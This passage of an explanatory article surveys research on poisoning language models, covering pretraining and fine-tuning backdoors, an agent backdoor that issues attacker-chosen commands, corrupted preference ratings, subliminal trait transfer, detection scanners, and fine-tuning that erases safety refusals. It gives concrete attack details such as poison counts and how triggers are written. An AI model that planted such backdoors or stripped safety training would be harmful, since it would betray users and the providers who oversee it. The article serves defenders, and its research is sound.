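420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The same 420,000 tokens made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text, more than 20 times their share of the largest model's, but they did not work better there. Charts from Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, show a final increase of about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 for the others.

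In the charts for the two largest models, perplexity after the trigger stayed low until the model had trained on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, then climbed steeply, which may be why 100 documents were too few. The threshold may therefore be well below 250, the next number the researchers tried. To explain why extra clean text didn't dilute the poison, Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also learn from fewer examples.

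They repeated the test with a different behaviour, switching from English to German, by resuming the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples the model was trained on. One poisoned Pythia model scored within a percentage point of the original on all eight standard tests. Its near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat at first but recovered quickly during further clean training, so poison introduced early in training may leave a more precise backdoor.

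Anthropic argues that the result helps defenders more than attackers, because an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into the corpus. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make it longer. But one long page might not work as well as many separate pages. Souly and colleagues found that poison was less efficient when many samples fell into the same training step, possibly because the model needs a certain number of successive adjustments.

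### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples they needed. They fitted a curve to the results:

success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the total number of examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. For an 80% success rate, the curve gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The curve is a rough description, since the researchers say other formulas could fit as well. It also never exceeds 86%, although one of their models complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present.

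They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service to switch languages. The attack passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. Collecting a hundred times as many support tickets would therefore give the headphone company little protection if the attacker could still get the same few dozen poisoned tickets into the set. The training settings mattered more than the size of the dataset. With 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90 as the researchers reduced the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the parameters.

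### What later training removes

Providers fine-tune a pretrained model before they release it. This stage, called post-training, might remove a backdoor.

Souly and colleagues found that further clean training weakens backdoors. In Pythia, the language switch worked almost every time at first, then faded slowly over at least 1,700 steps of clean pretraining. In Llama, when all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero.

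Souly and colleagues also tried a simple imitation of safety training, using German questions with English answers. About 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and a longer round brought it almost to zero in Pythia. But these examples targeted the behaviour the researchers had planted, and a provider that doesn't know what a backdoor does can't write examples against it. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only a narrow set of behaviours and did not put their poisoned models through realistic post-training.

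Older results are mixed on whether backdoors survive later training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic fine-tuned backdoors into models from the Claude family and found that standard safety training failed to remove them, particularly in larger models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad. Adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour, could teach a model to hide its trigger better. The researchers had inserted those backdoors directly, whereas *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* planted them through the pre-training corpus. Its backdoor that made the model produce gibberish survived post-training, but the one that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not.

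### A backdoor that survived

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a harmful backdoor from the pretraining corpus to a finished agent that writes commands for a computer to run. The backdoor was meant to make the agent write a command that the attacker had chosen. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. Each model then went through three stages of clean post-training: example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and practice on command-line tasks that software could check.

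The experiments tested two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was ordinary text that the victim's requests would naturally contain, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything after the poisoning. The table gives success rates after all post-training, averaged over three training runs. "In 32 tries" is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 answers contained the attacker's command.

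| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary text, in 32 tries | Ordinary text, single try | Rare string, in 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Counting a success in any of 32 tries makes sense for an agent that meets the trigger repeatedly, but it makes the attack look stronger than it is on any one occasion. If every try with the rare string had an independent 1.8% chance of success, about 44% of prompts would give at least one success in 32 tries (1 − 0.982³²). The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated on certain prompts or in certain runs. For the middle-sized model with the ordinary trigger, success in 32 tries ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across runs.

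The large gap between the two triggers may come partly from the requests in which they appeared. The ordinary text appeared in requests to set up software, where the attacker's command would not look out of place, while the rare string appeared beside unrelated tasks. Hu and colleagues found that without a trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of answers. But the controls they describe do not include setup requests with the ordinary text removed, so some of the 92.7% could come from the type of request.

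Post-training made this backdoor easier to detect. Straight after pretraining, the ordinary trigger worked on an average of 30.2% of prompts in the largest model, and in one run on only 1.3%. After the first stage of post-training, the average rose to 92.0%. The researchers attribute the low rates after pretraining to the model not yet having learned the conversation format used in the tests. A provider that tests only the pretrained model could therefore miss a backdoor that works well in the product.

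#### Stating a rule works better than demonstrating it

Hu and colleagues wrote two kinds of poisoned documents. Some showed the behaviour in sample conversations where the agent met the trigger and gave the command. Others looked like ordinary technical documents and mentioned the rule in passing, as an established fact. In the largest model, stating the rule produced the 92.7% in the table, and demonstrating it produced 3.2%. With the rare string, the figures were 10.5% and 0.0%.

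They suggest that clean conversations in post-training overwrite a habit of responding in a certain way but not a false fact, because nothing in those conversations contradicts it. The demonstrations were also at a disadvantage because the researchers wrote them in formats other than the provider's conversation format, which an outsider can't know. A real attacker would face the same problem, though, and would do better to write plain prose, which is also harder to filter out.

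#### How much poison that took

At about 200 tokens per document, 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is around 500,000 documents. At the inclusion rate Graf and colleagues estimated for comments, an attacker would need roughly 385 million attempts to get that many into a corpus, about 2,000 times as many as for 250 documents.

Smaller amounts of poisoned text had much less effect. In a single run of the largest model with the rare string, 2,500 documents gave a success rate of 1.4% in 32 tries, or 0.07% per try. A run with 50,000 documents had a slightly lower rate, 0.8%, so differences this small are probably noise. The command never appeared without the trigger, which suggests that the 2,500 documents had some effect, though a weak one. With 250 documents, all five runs ended with a success rate of 0%.

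This is consistent with Souly and colleagues' results, because they planted simpler behaviours and mostly measured them before any post-training. Their documents were also about eight times longer than Hu and colleagues', so their 250 documents (420,000 tokens) are closer in total length to Hu and colleagues' set of 2,500 (500,000 tokens) than to the set of 250 (50,000 tokens). Neither study shows that 250 documents can plant a harmful behaviour that survives to a finished product.

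### Are larger models safer?

Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor they tested worked better in larger models, but Graf and colleagues found that instruction tuning removed more of the poison's effect from their larger models. Commercial models could be more or less vulnerable than the models in these studies, depending on which pattern continues.

The amount of poison doesn't explain the disagreement. Both studies poisoned 0.1% of tokens in their main comparison. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, including about 100 million poisoned tokens. Graf and colleagues trained larger models on more text, so the number of poisoned tokens rose from about 2.6 million for the smallest to 52 million for the largest. Their largest models kept less of the effect despite the additional poison.

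The kind of poison probably matters more. Graf and colleagues used only 40 short question-and-answer passages for each pair of brands, so their largest model was trained on each passage about 26,000 times. Hu and colleagues wrote hundreds of thousands of different documents around one rule. Repetition may have taught Graf and colleagues' models particular wordings, which instruction tuning then displaced, while the variety in Hu and colleagues' documents may have taught a rule that applied in new situations. Hu and colleagues also used demonstrations, which are closer to question-and-answer passages, and the effects of these mostly failed to survive too.

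The studies also measured different things. Graf and colleagues compared the probabilities of two sentences, which even a very small model can supply. Hu and colleagues looked for a complete, correct command, which a small model may lack the skill to produce. Souly and colleagues chose language switching partly to avoid this problem, since their measure doesn't reward a more capable model. They also found little difference between model sizes in their gibberish tests.

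The increase with size in Hu and colleagues' results is also less steady at lower doses. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the result was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Each figure comes from a single run, which is too few to establish a trend, and the total amount of text differed between runs. Assuming that size protects a model from a backdoor would be unwise, but the evidence that size makes a backdoor worse comes from three fairly small models.

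### Keeping poison out of the corpus

If an attack needs a certain number of poisoned documents, a filter can stop it without catching them all. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, 250 documents were enough and 100 were too few, so removing 150 would have stopped the attack. But an attacker who expects a filter can plant more. If the filter catches 99% of them, the attacker has to plant 25,000 documents to get 250 through, and a program can write that many in a day or so.

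Filters that look for improbable text would catch much of the gibberish, but they would also discard some legitimate pages that contain odd text. They would do little against a rule stated in ordinary prose. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), Wassim Bouaziz and colleagues used mathematical optimisation to craft training text that teaches a model how to respond to a particular trigger that never appears in the text. A provider that later discovered the trigger would not find it by searching the corpus.

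Hu and colleagues suggest relying more on trusted sources. Like Graf and colleagues, they also suggest giving anonymous web text less weight. Neither measure requires anyone to identify which text is poisoned.

### Scanning a finished model

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can inspect it before using it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour, and bases it on three signs of a backdoor:

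- A backdoored model tends to reproduce its own poisoned training examples when someone prompts it with the special markers from its conversation format.
- When a prompt contains the trigger, the model's attention concentrates on it almost regardless of the other words, and the output becomes much less random.
- Part of a trigger, sometimes a single token, is often enough to set off the behaviour.

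The scanner extracts memorised text from the model, scores pieces of it for these signs and lists the most likely triggers. Because of the third sign, a defender can find a backdoor through a near-miss, without guessing the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that substitute words could set off backdoors. But in one of the Llama models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned, near-miss prompts failed to trigger the behaviour 93% of the time.

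Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and it can miss other kinds of backdoor. It also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned training text. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of such memorisation in a backdoored model of their own.

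Their alternative starts with a public model that they assume is clean. They train it to imitate the suspect model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a prompt, on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then run both models on a larger collection and score each prompt x by how far apart they still are:

score(x) = Σ ‖h_ref(x) − h_sus(x)‖

Here h_ref and h_sus are the activations of the imitating model and the suspect model at one layer, and the sum runs over all layers. The ordinary prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the imitating model never learns the hidden behaviour. The two models therefore differ most on prompts that trigger that behaviour or come close to triggering it.

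The researchers tested their method on 518 groups of prompts. One of their backdoored models quoted a villain whenever a user gushed about a certain series of novels. On a ranking scale where 1 is perfect and random order scores about 0.18, the method scored 0.78 when it compared only the direction of the activations. It scored only 0.40, against 0.17 for random order, on a model that someone else had built to respond to a fixed string. This may be because few ordinary prompts resemble a meaningless string. The researchers had also added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain some, so the results may overstate how well the method works. An attacker who tried to keep the suspect model's activations close to those of a clean model could not hide the backdoor without weakening it.

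Attackers who adapt have defeated at least one other detector. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to find a trigger from a model's parameters without running the model. The method identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but it succeeded in 0 of 16 cases against an attacker who had adapted to it.

Finding a trigger is not always enough to repair a model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless language-switching backdoors in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and found internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. Some of those features did not control the language switching, and suppressing it required finding and switching off other features.

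If the headphone company uses its model through a provider's online service, it can't use any of these methods, because they all require access to the model's internals. It has to rely on the provider to scan the model.

### Limiting what the model can do

The company does control what its assistant may do. Hu and colleagues consider checks on an agent's actions more practical than trying to guarantee clean data. A builder can run the agent in an isolated environment with few permissions, allow only approved commands and require a person to confirm risky ones. These measures work even if nobody knows the trigger, because the agent must still issue a command to do damage. If the headphone company's refund software rejects any refund above $50 without a supervisor's approval, a hidden phrase in a customer's message cannot bypass that rule.

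Such limits don't help when the text itself is harmful, as when an assistant gives customers false safety advice. They also do little to stop a coding agent from inserting a subtle weakness into a program it is allowed to edit. Hu and colleagues planted only one fixed command and leave open whether poisoned pretraining text could make an agent write flaws tailored to each program.

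## Fine-tuning data altered by outsiders

The headphone company chooses the examples it uses for fine-tuning, but other people write most of them. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) lists the usual sources as existing datasets, text generated by other models, and examples that people write or select by hand. A support assistant can also learn from customers' tickets and the ratings users give its answers.

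### Who supplies the examples

Suppose the headphone company wants more than its 5,000 closed tickets and collects examples from everyone it can.

| Contributor | What they supply | What an attacker could change |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Questions in reused tickets | Repeat a false claim about one product until some staff replies accept it |
| Contractors | New or rewritten replies | Send owners of one product to a fake repair service |
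| Publishers of public datasets | General customer-service conversations | Hide a trigger and a chosen response among thousands of ordinary conversations |
| Users who rate answers | Votes for the better answer | Reward answers that promise refunds outside the policy |
| Other models | Generated questions and replies | Give the generating model a hidden instruction, or offer a tampered model |

Customers have the least control over fine-tuning data. Developers usually train a model to predict only the reply, so a customer's words matter mainly if an employee repeats or accepts them. A contractor has more control because they can write both the question and the reply.

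An agent that uses software tools may also learn from recordings of earlier sessions. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which Boisvert and colleagues hid triggers where an agent works, such as in invisible elements of a web page. Tampering with a tiny share of the recordings planted a backdoor and improved the agent's performance, which a developer would probably take as a sign that training had gone well. Mainstream safety tools classified all the poisoned recordings as harmless.

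### Instruction poisoning

A fine-tuning example pairs an instruction with a response. In instruction poisoning, the attacker supplies pairs that always match a certain phrase or topic with a response the attacker chose. Suppose 50 support tickets mention one model of earbuds, and every reply sends the customer to the same outside website for repairs. The assistant learns to give out that address for those earbuds, much as a model learns a backdoor from pretraining text. Tests on other products look normal.

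According to the survey by Li and colleagues, a 2023 study by Wan and colleagues created poisoned pairs using gradients, which measure how a small change affects the training penalty. These pairs made a model misclassify text across many tasks. In another 2023 study, Shu and colleagues had another language model write the responses in the poisoned pairs, so that the model trained on them inserted content the attacker chose or refused harmless requests.

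Kim and Lee poisoned 20% of Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions and responses, to test four kinds of trigger meant to make a model answer abusively: a rare string, an irrelevant sentence, a grammatical pattern and the writing style of GPT-4o. On Llama 2 7B, the triggers worked on 84% to 96% of 218 test instructions. On the newer Qwen3 8B, the grammatical pattern worked on 88%, but the rare string, which a person could spot most easily, was the weakest trigger and worked on only 49%.

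Few outsiders could supply 20% of a dataset, but Souly and colleagues needed only a few dozen examples to plant a backdoor during fine-tuning. An attack's success also depends on the model. Li and colleagues re-ran a selection of fine-tuning attacks on newer models and found that success did not rise steadily with model size. One of these attacks plants a backdoor using examples in a few languages, then triggers it in others. Earlier work had reported near-perfect results on larger models, but in their tests the attack failed completely on the models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

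### Corrupting the ratings

Developers also train models on preferences. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give the chosen answer a higher score, commonly by minimising this penalty:

penalty = −log σ(r₊ − r₋), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here r₊ and r₋ are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. The developer then trains the assistant to produce answers that score highly. In preference poisoning, the attacker alters ratings so that the reward model scores the wrong answers higher. The answers themselves may be genuine.

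The formula gives a rough estimate of how many false ratings an attacker needs. Suppose raters compare a correct answer with a wrong one many times, and a share f of the ratings are false. The penalty is lowest when the correct answer scores higher by ln((1 − f) / f). With 10% false ratings, the gap is about 2.2, so the reward model still prefers the correct answer. It prefers the wrong answer only when more than half the ratings are false. Scattering false ratings across the whole dataset therefore achieves little. But if only 20 ratings concern refunds for opened earbuds, 11 false ones could be enough. In practice the threshold is less sharp, because a reward model also learns from ratings on related subjects.

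An attacker who uses a trigger avoids competing with other raters, because nobody else rates prompts that contain it. Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr demonstrated this in 2023 with a secret word that made a model give harmful answers. PoisonBench, a benchmark from 2024, compared how vulnerable different models are to poisoned preference data.

#### When a model does the rating

Many developers now use a language model as the rater, which gives whoever controls that model a great many votes. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had a neutral model write five number sequences for each prompt. A judge, which was another copy of the same model, then scored every sequence by how much more likely it became when the judge's system prompt professed a love of cats:

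score = log p(sequence | cat prompt) − log p(sequence | neutral prompt)

The researchers labelled the highest-scoring number sequence as preferred and the lowest as rejected, then trained the first model on these pairs. The numbers had nothing to do with cats, and the model that generated them had no bias. Even so, the first model's preference for cats rose by 5.5 points compared with a control model. When the researchers swapped the labels, it fell by 7.9 points.

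The judge picks the best and worst of five sequences, which allows 20 outcomes, so each choice can carry about 4.3 bits rather than the single bit per comparison that Magistrali and colleagues describe. The effect was weaker for pandas than for cats and lions. The main experiment also needed the judge's exact probabilities, which a company that buys ratings as text wouldn't normally use.

An attacker may not have to change any ratings. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) studied a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that selects pairs from an existing preference dataset. The method measures how much a system prompt about loving owls shifts a model towards the preferred answer in each pair, and keeps the pairs with the largest shifts. Training on the selected pairs could give a small model a preference for owls. A contractor hired to shrink a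 large public dataset could select pairs this way, and every pair the company received would match one in the original dataset.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to it, which they named subliminal learning. Their experiment had four steps:

1. They gave one copy of a model, the teacher, a trait such as a preference for owls, through a system prompt or through fine-tuning.
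2. The teacher continued short sequences of numbers, and the researchers discarded any output that contained anything else.
3. They fine-tuned a second copy without the trait, the student, on the remaining numbers.
4. They asked the student for its favourite animal.

The student often named the owl. Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25,800 sequences from a teacher that favoured cats, and one student named the cat 87% of the time. Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. According to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, students of teachers that gave malicious answers became more likely to give unethical and dangerous answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

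#### Why numbers can carry a preference

Part of the explanation is mathematical. Suppose teacher and student start with the same parameters, and the teacher's trait consists of a small change Δ to them. On any prompt, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by roughly JΔ, where J is a matrix that records how the output changes with each parameter. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's parameters by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

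Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

This can't be negative, whatever the prompt is about. Learning to imitate the teacher's numbers therefore moves the student towards the teacher's other traits, or at least not away from them. The argument covers one small step and depends on the two models sharing a starting point. If they began with different parameters, the difference between their outputs would no longer be JΔ.

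A system prompt can give a teacher model a trait without changing its parameters. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that such a prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's activations, and that fine-tuning builds a similar vector into the student. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it generated its numbers, the student picked up almost none of the trait. Adding the vector also changes unrelated output, such as which numbers come next, and these changes differ from model to model.

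#### Does the student need the same starting model?

Cloud and colleagues found that transfer worked only when teacher and student came from the same or very similar base models. Experiments in 2026 showed that this condition is a matter of degree. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used small open models whose developers had varied the initial parameters and the order of the training text separately. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, by a median of 35 percentage points. When both the initial parameters and the order differed, 19% did, by a median of 0.8 points, although one student's preference rose by 61 points.

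The effect can also occur between models from different companies. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama model on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher that favoured cats. Before training, the Llama model never named the cat in 1,000 answers, and afterwards it did so in a few percent. A Qwen student given the same training named the cat in 57% to 80% of answers.

A hidden preference passes between different models more easily through ordinary language than through numbers. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues used a system prompt to instruct a Gemma 3 model to favour a target, such as Ronald Reagan or Catholicism, and had it answer everyday instructions briefly. They removed answers that referred to the target, first with about 100 search patterns and then with a language model that had been told about the attack. After training on 20,000 of the remaining examples,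 Qwen3 14B named Reagan in 96% of answers to questions about its favourites, Llama 3.1 8B in 74%, and the newer Gemma 4 in 6%. Models trained on clean examples never named him.

The headphone company could easily meet the original condition by accident. If it generates extra support conversations with the same model it later fine-tunes, the teacher and student match exactly. An outsider would still have to either influence the generating model, perhaps by contributing to its system prompt, or sell the company conversations generated by a biased copy of that model.

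#### How fragile is the effect?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common shortcut in fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small added matrices, whose rank limits how many directions the change can take. In their tests, transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters.

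Feng and colleagues traced the peak to using one learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the trait best. With 25,800 sequences, the trait's rate was 87% at rank 1 but only 3% when they trained all the parameters. Training all the parameters on 500,000 sequences did transfer the trait strongly. The effect therefore doesn't require LoRA, but LoRA makes it much easier to produce, and companies often choose LoRA because it is cheap.

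Nief and colleagues also found that the trait often disappeared when the student ran with a different system prompt from the one used in training. A student named the wolf 50% of the time with the matching prompt and 13% with no system prompt. This limits the risk, but less for a support assistant, which normally runs with the same system prompt that a careful builder would use to fine-tune it.

Most of these experiments concern favourite animals, but *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) transferred more complicated behaviour through numbers. One teacher answered in French whenever a question contained a female name. Its student did so for 23.5% of such questions and for none with male names. Another student learned to cheat at computer chess in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% before training. However, both students learned from the teacher's probabilities for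 its 32 most likely next tokens as well as from the numbers it wrote, and a contributor who supplies plain text can't provide those probabilities. The French backdoor also transferred through text alone, but that version used 4.5 million sequences, far more than a headphone company would be likely to accept from an outsider.

#### Why reading the examples doesn't help

A reviewer can reject a ticket that contains a fake repair address, but in subliminal learning there may be no single example to reject. An unbiased model could have written any one of the number sequences, and the bias lies partly in how often certain numbers occur across thousands of them. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in a dataset with random draws that preserved only the frequencies of the teacher's first numbers. The new data still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in one family of models and 5% to 36%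 in another. So frequencies carry part of the signal, and the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt carries the rest.

Designing a filter also requires knowing which frequencies matter, and these depend on the student's parameters. Alex Cloud told Scientific American that even the model that generated the numbers did no better than chance at identifying which ones went with a trait. In the same article, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the researchers had failed to remove every meaningful reference.

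Her suspicion seems partly right for Phantom Transfer. Feng and colleagues found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one in 200 examples in the Catholicism dataset. When they generated a new dataset and screened it with a different model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, student models named Catholicism about half as often. About half of the effect remained, so either the screening missed more clues or the data also carried a signal that no reader could interpret.

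### What filters and screening catch

Filters work well when poisoned examples look unusual. Draganov and colleagues tested two filters on a standard backdoor dataset, and both caught 100% of the poisoned examples. One compared word frequencies with those in a reference dataset. The other used a language model to look for suspicious themes and remove matching examples.

On Phantom Transfer data, neither the word filter nor the screening model caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, even when the researchers gave the screening model the target and explained how the attack worked. The word filter did little better than guessing, flagging 4.1% to 5.1% of poisoned examples and 3.6% of clean ones. But the test favoured the attack, because the researchers had cleaned the poisoned data with GPT-5.1-mini and then used the same model to screen it. The model had therefore already removed most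 of what it could recognise. A company should screen contributed examples with a model that its contributors are unlikely to use.

Rewriting every response with another model had mixed results. It cut the rate at which GPT-4.1 mini named Reagan from 78% to 24%, but the rate for the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which understates the drop for Reagan, but the defence is too inconsistent to rely on.

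Anomaly filters can also run after training, on the user's message. ONION uses a small language model to find and delete words that make a sentence improbable. In Kim and Lee's tests on Llama 2, it lowered the rare string's success rate from 84% to 29%. The grammatical pattern still worked 87% of the time, because no single word in it is out of place.

### Training against an unknown trigger

Kim and Lee propose planting harmless backdoors on purpose and then removing them, in the hope that the attacker's backdoor goes too. The defender first adds four triggers, each paired with a string of random words, to a total of 4% of the dataset. Training on this mixture is meant to make the model represent all the triggers, including the attacker's, in a similar way. The defender then takes 128 examples that a person has checked, inserts the defensive triggers and trains the model further with this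 penalty:

L = CE(x, y) − λ log σ(π(y | x′) / π(y′ | x′))

CE(x, y) is the ordinary training loss on the correct response y to instruction x. The second term uses x′, the same instruction with a defensive trigger, and rewards the model for making the correct response more probable than the random words y′. The weight of this term, λ, is set to 0.1. The defender doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger or its effect.

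The method reduced the rate of abusive answers from between 49% and 96% to below 1% for all four triggers on both main models. Further training alone, on the same 128 clean examples, left the grammatical pattern working 95% of the time on Llama 2 and 80% on Qwen3 8B. The method also made answers to ordinary instructions worse. The defended Qwen3 models gave acceptable answers 77% to 81% of the time, compared with 90% for an unpoisoned model.

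Those results are impressive for a dataset that was one-fifth poisoned, but the attackers in the experiment didn't know about the defence or adapt to it. The second stage needs a custom penalty, so a company that can only upload examples to a provider's fine-tuning service couldn't use it. A subliminal preference also has no trigger that the method could merge with its own.

### Limiting what one contributor can supply

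A company can cap each contributor's data without having to recognise poison, but the right kind of cap depends on the attack. Draganov and colleagues found that Phantom Transfer depends on the share of examples that are poisoned. It worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones. A company can therefore limit this attack by diluting a contributor's examples with other data. Dilution hardly helps against a triggered backdoor, which needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned examples, so the company has to cap the number of examples it accepts from each contributor.

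None of these studies tested a cap, but Souly and colleagues needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which allows a rough estimate. If the headphone company accepted at most five tickets per customer, an attacker would need 10 to 18 accounts, which cost almost nothing to create. If it also required a verified purchase, the attacker would have to buy 10 to 18 pairs of headphones. Votes need a limit per subject as well as per person, because a few votes can decide a question that hardly anyone else rates.

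A cap of five makes no sense for a contractor hired to write 1,000 replies. Instead, the company can have a second person check the links, product claims and refund promises in those replies. It can also record who wrote each reply, so that it can remove a bad contributor's work and retrain the model. A generating model is even harder to limit, since it may write every example. Choosing a generating model from a different family than the model being trained weakens transfer through numbers, but the Phantom Transfer results show that this isn't enough to stop transfer through ordinary prose.

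### Checking the fine-tuned model

Since the data may look clean, the company also has to examine the fine-tuned model. Draganov and colleagues asked models direct questions, such as what their favourite thing was, and had GPT-5 judge the answers. This method flagged a problem in 100% of tests on a model with a pro-Reagan bias, but also in 30% of tests on a clean model. It did much worse when the bias appeared only after a trigger.

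Other methods examine the model's activations or parameters. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports that comparing a model's activations before and after narrow fine-tuning can reveal what the training was about. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) used trained parameters to identify the hidden trait of nearly every student tested. A builder that rents a model can't run either check, but it can ask the model the same questions about brands, repairs and refunds before and after fine-tuning, and investigate any change it can't trace to its tickets.

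## Fine-tuning data that weakens a model's safety training

Providers use safety training to teach their models to refuse harmful requests and behave decently towards users. Later fine-tuning can undo some of this training, even if no outsider has poisoned the data. A customer can cause this deliberately by training on harmful answers, or accidentally by training on data that contains nothing harmful. Training on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, can also change a model's behaviour on subjects unrelated to code.

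### Training refusals away

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the first clear demonstration of both deliberate and accidental damage to safety training. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service and Llama 2 7B Chat on their own machines. Their test had 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that the providers' policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share that scored 5.

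The deliberate attack used 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests, paired with answers that complied, as fine-tuning data. Ten examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8% for less than $0.20. Llama 2's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with 10 examples and to 80.3% with 50. The training and test requests did not overlap, so the models had learned to comply with harmful requests in general.

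They then tried ten conversations with no harmful content that taught the models to put obedience first. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from 0% to 87.3%, and Llama 2's reached 72.1%. The test prompts imitated the training conversations, which helped the attack, but the same system prompt had not overcome either model's safety training before fine-tuning.

Bigger models of that period were no safer. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that Lermen and Rogers-Smith cheaply fine-tuned Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters, which cut refusals of unsafe instructions from 100% to about 1%. Zhan and colleagues removed GPT-4's safeguards with 340 examples. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company offers supervised fine-tuning only for the GPT-4.1 family, so outsiders can't repeat such tests on its newest models.

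### Damage nobody intended

Qi and colleagues imitated an honest customer by training the same two models on public instruction sets. One pass through Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate on 330 test instructions from 5.5% to 31.8%. Dolly, another general-purpose set, raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. Llama 2's rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1% with Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% with Dolly. High learning rates and small batches (few examples per update) generally made the damage worse. Harmfulness rose consistently more on some subjects, including malware and fraud.

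Accidental damage still occurs in newer models, though the amount varies. Li, Liu and colleagues ran their own tests for their survey and found that harmless examples alone could compromise instruction-tuned models. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary data did comparatively modest damage to Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. They also found that content filters flag some examples in datasets that researchers had treated as harmless, so those examples may have caused part of the damage reported earlier.

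Their explanation of how harmless data can weaken refusals starts with questions that a cautious model refuses unnecessarily. Suppose a customer asks the headphone company how to kill the noise in his left earbud, and the model refuses because of the word "kill". The closed ticket contains a helpful answer, so fine-tuning on it teaches the model to answer such questions. The company wants this change from refusing to complying, but harmful examples produce the same change, and it may spread to requests the model ought to refuse.

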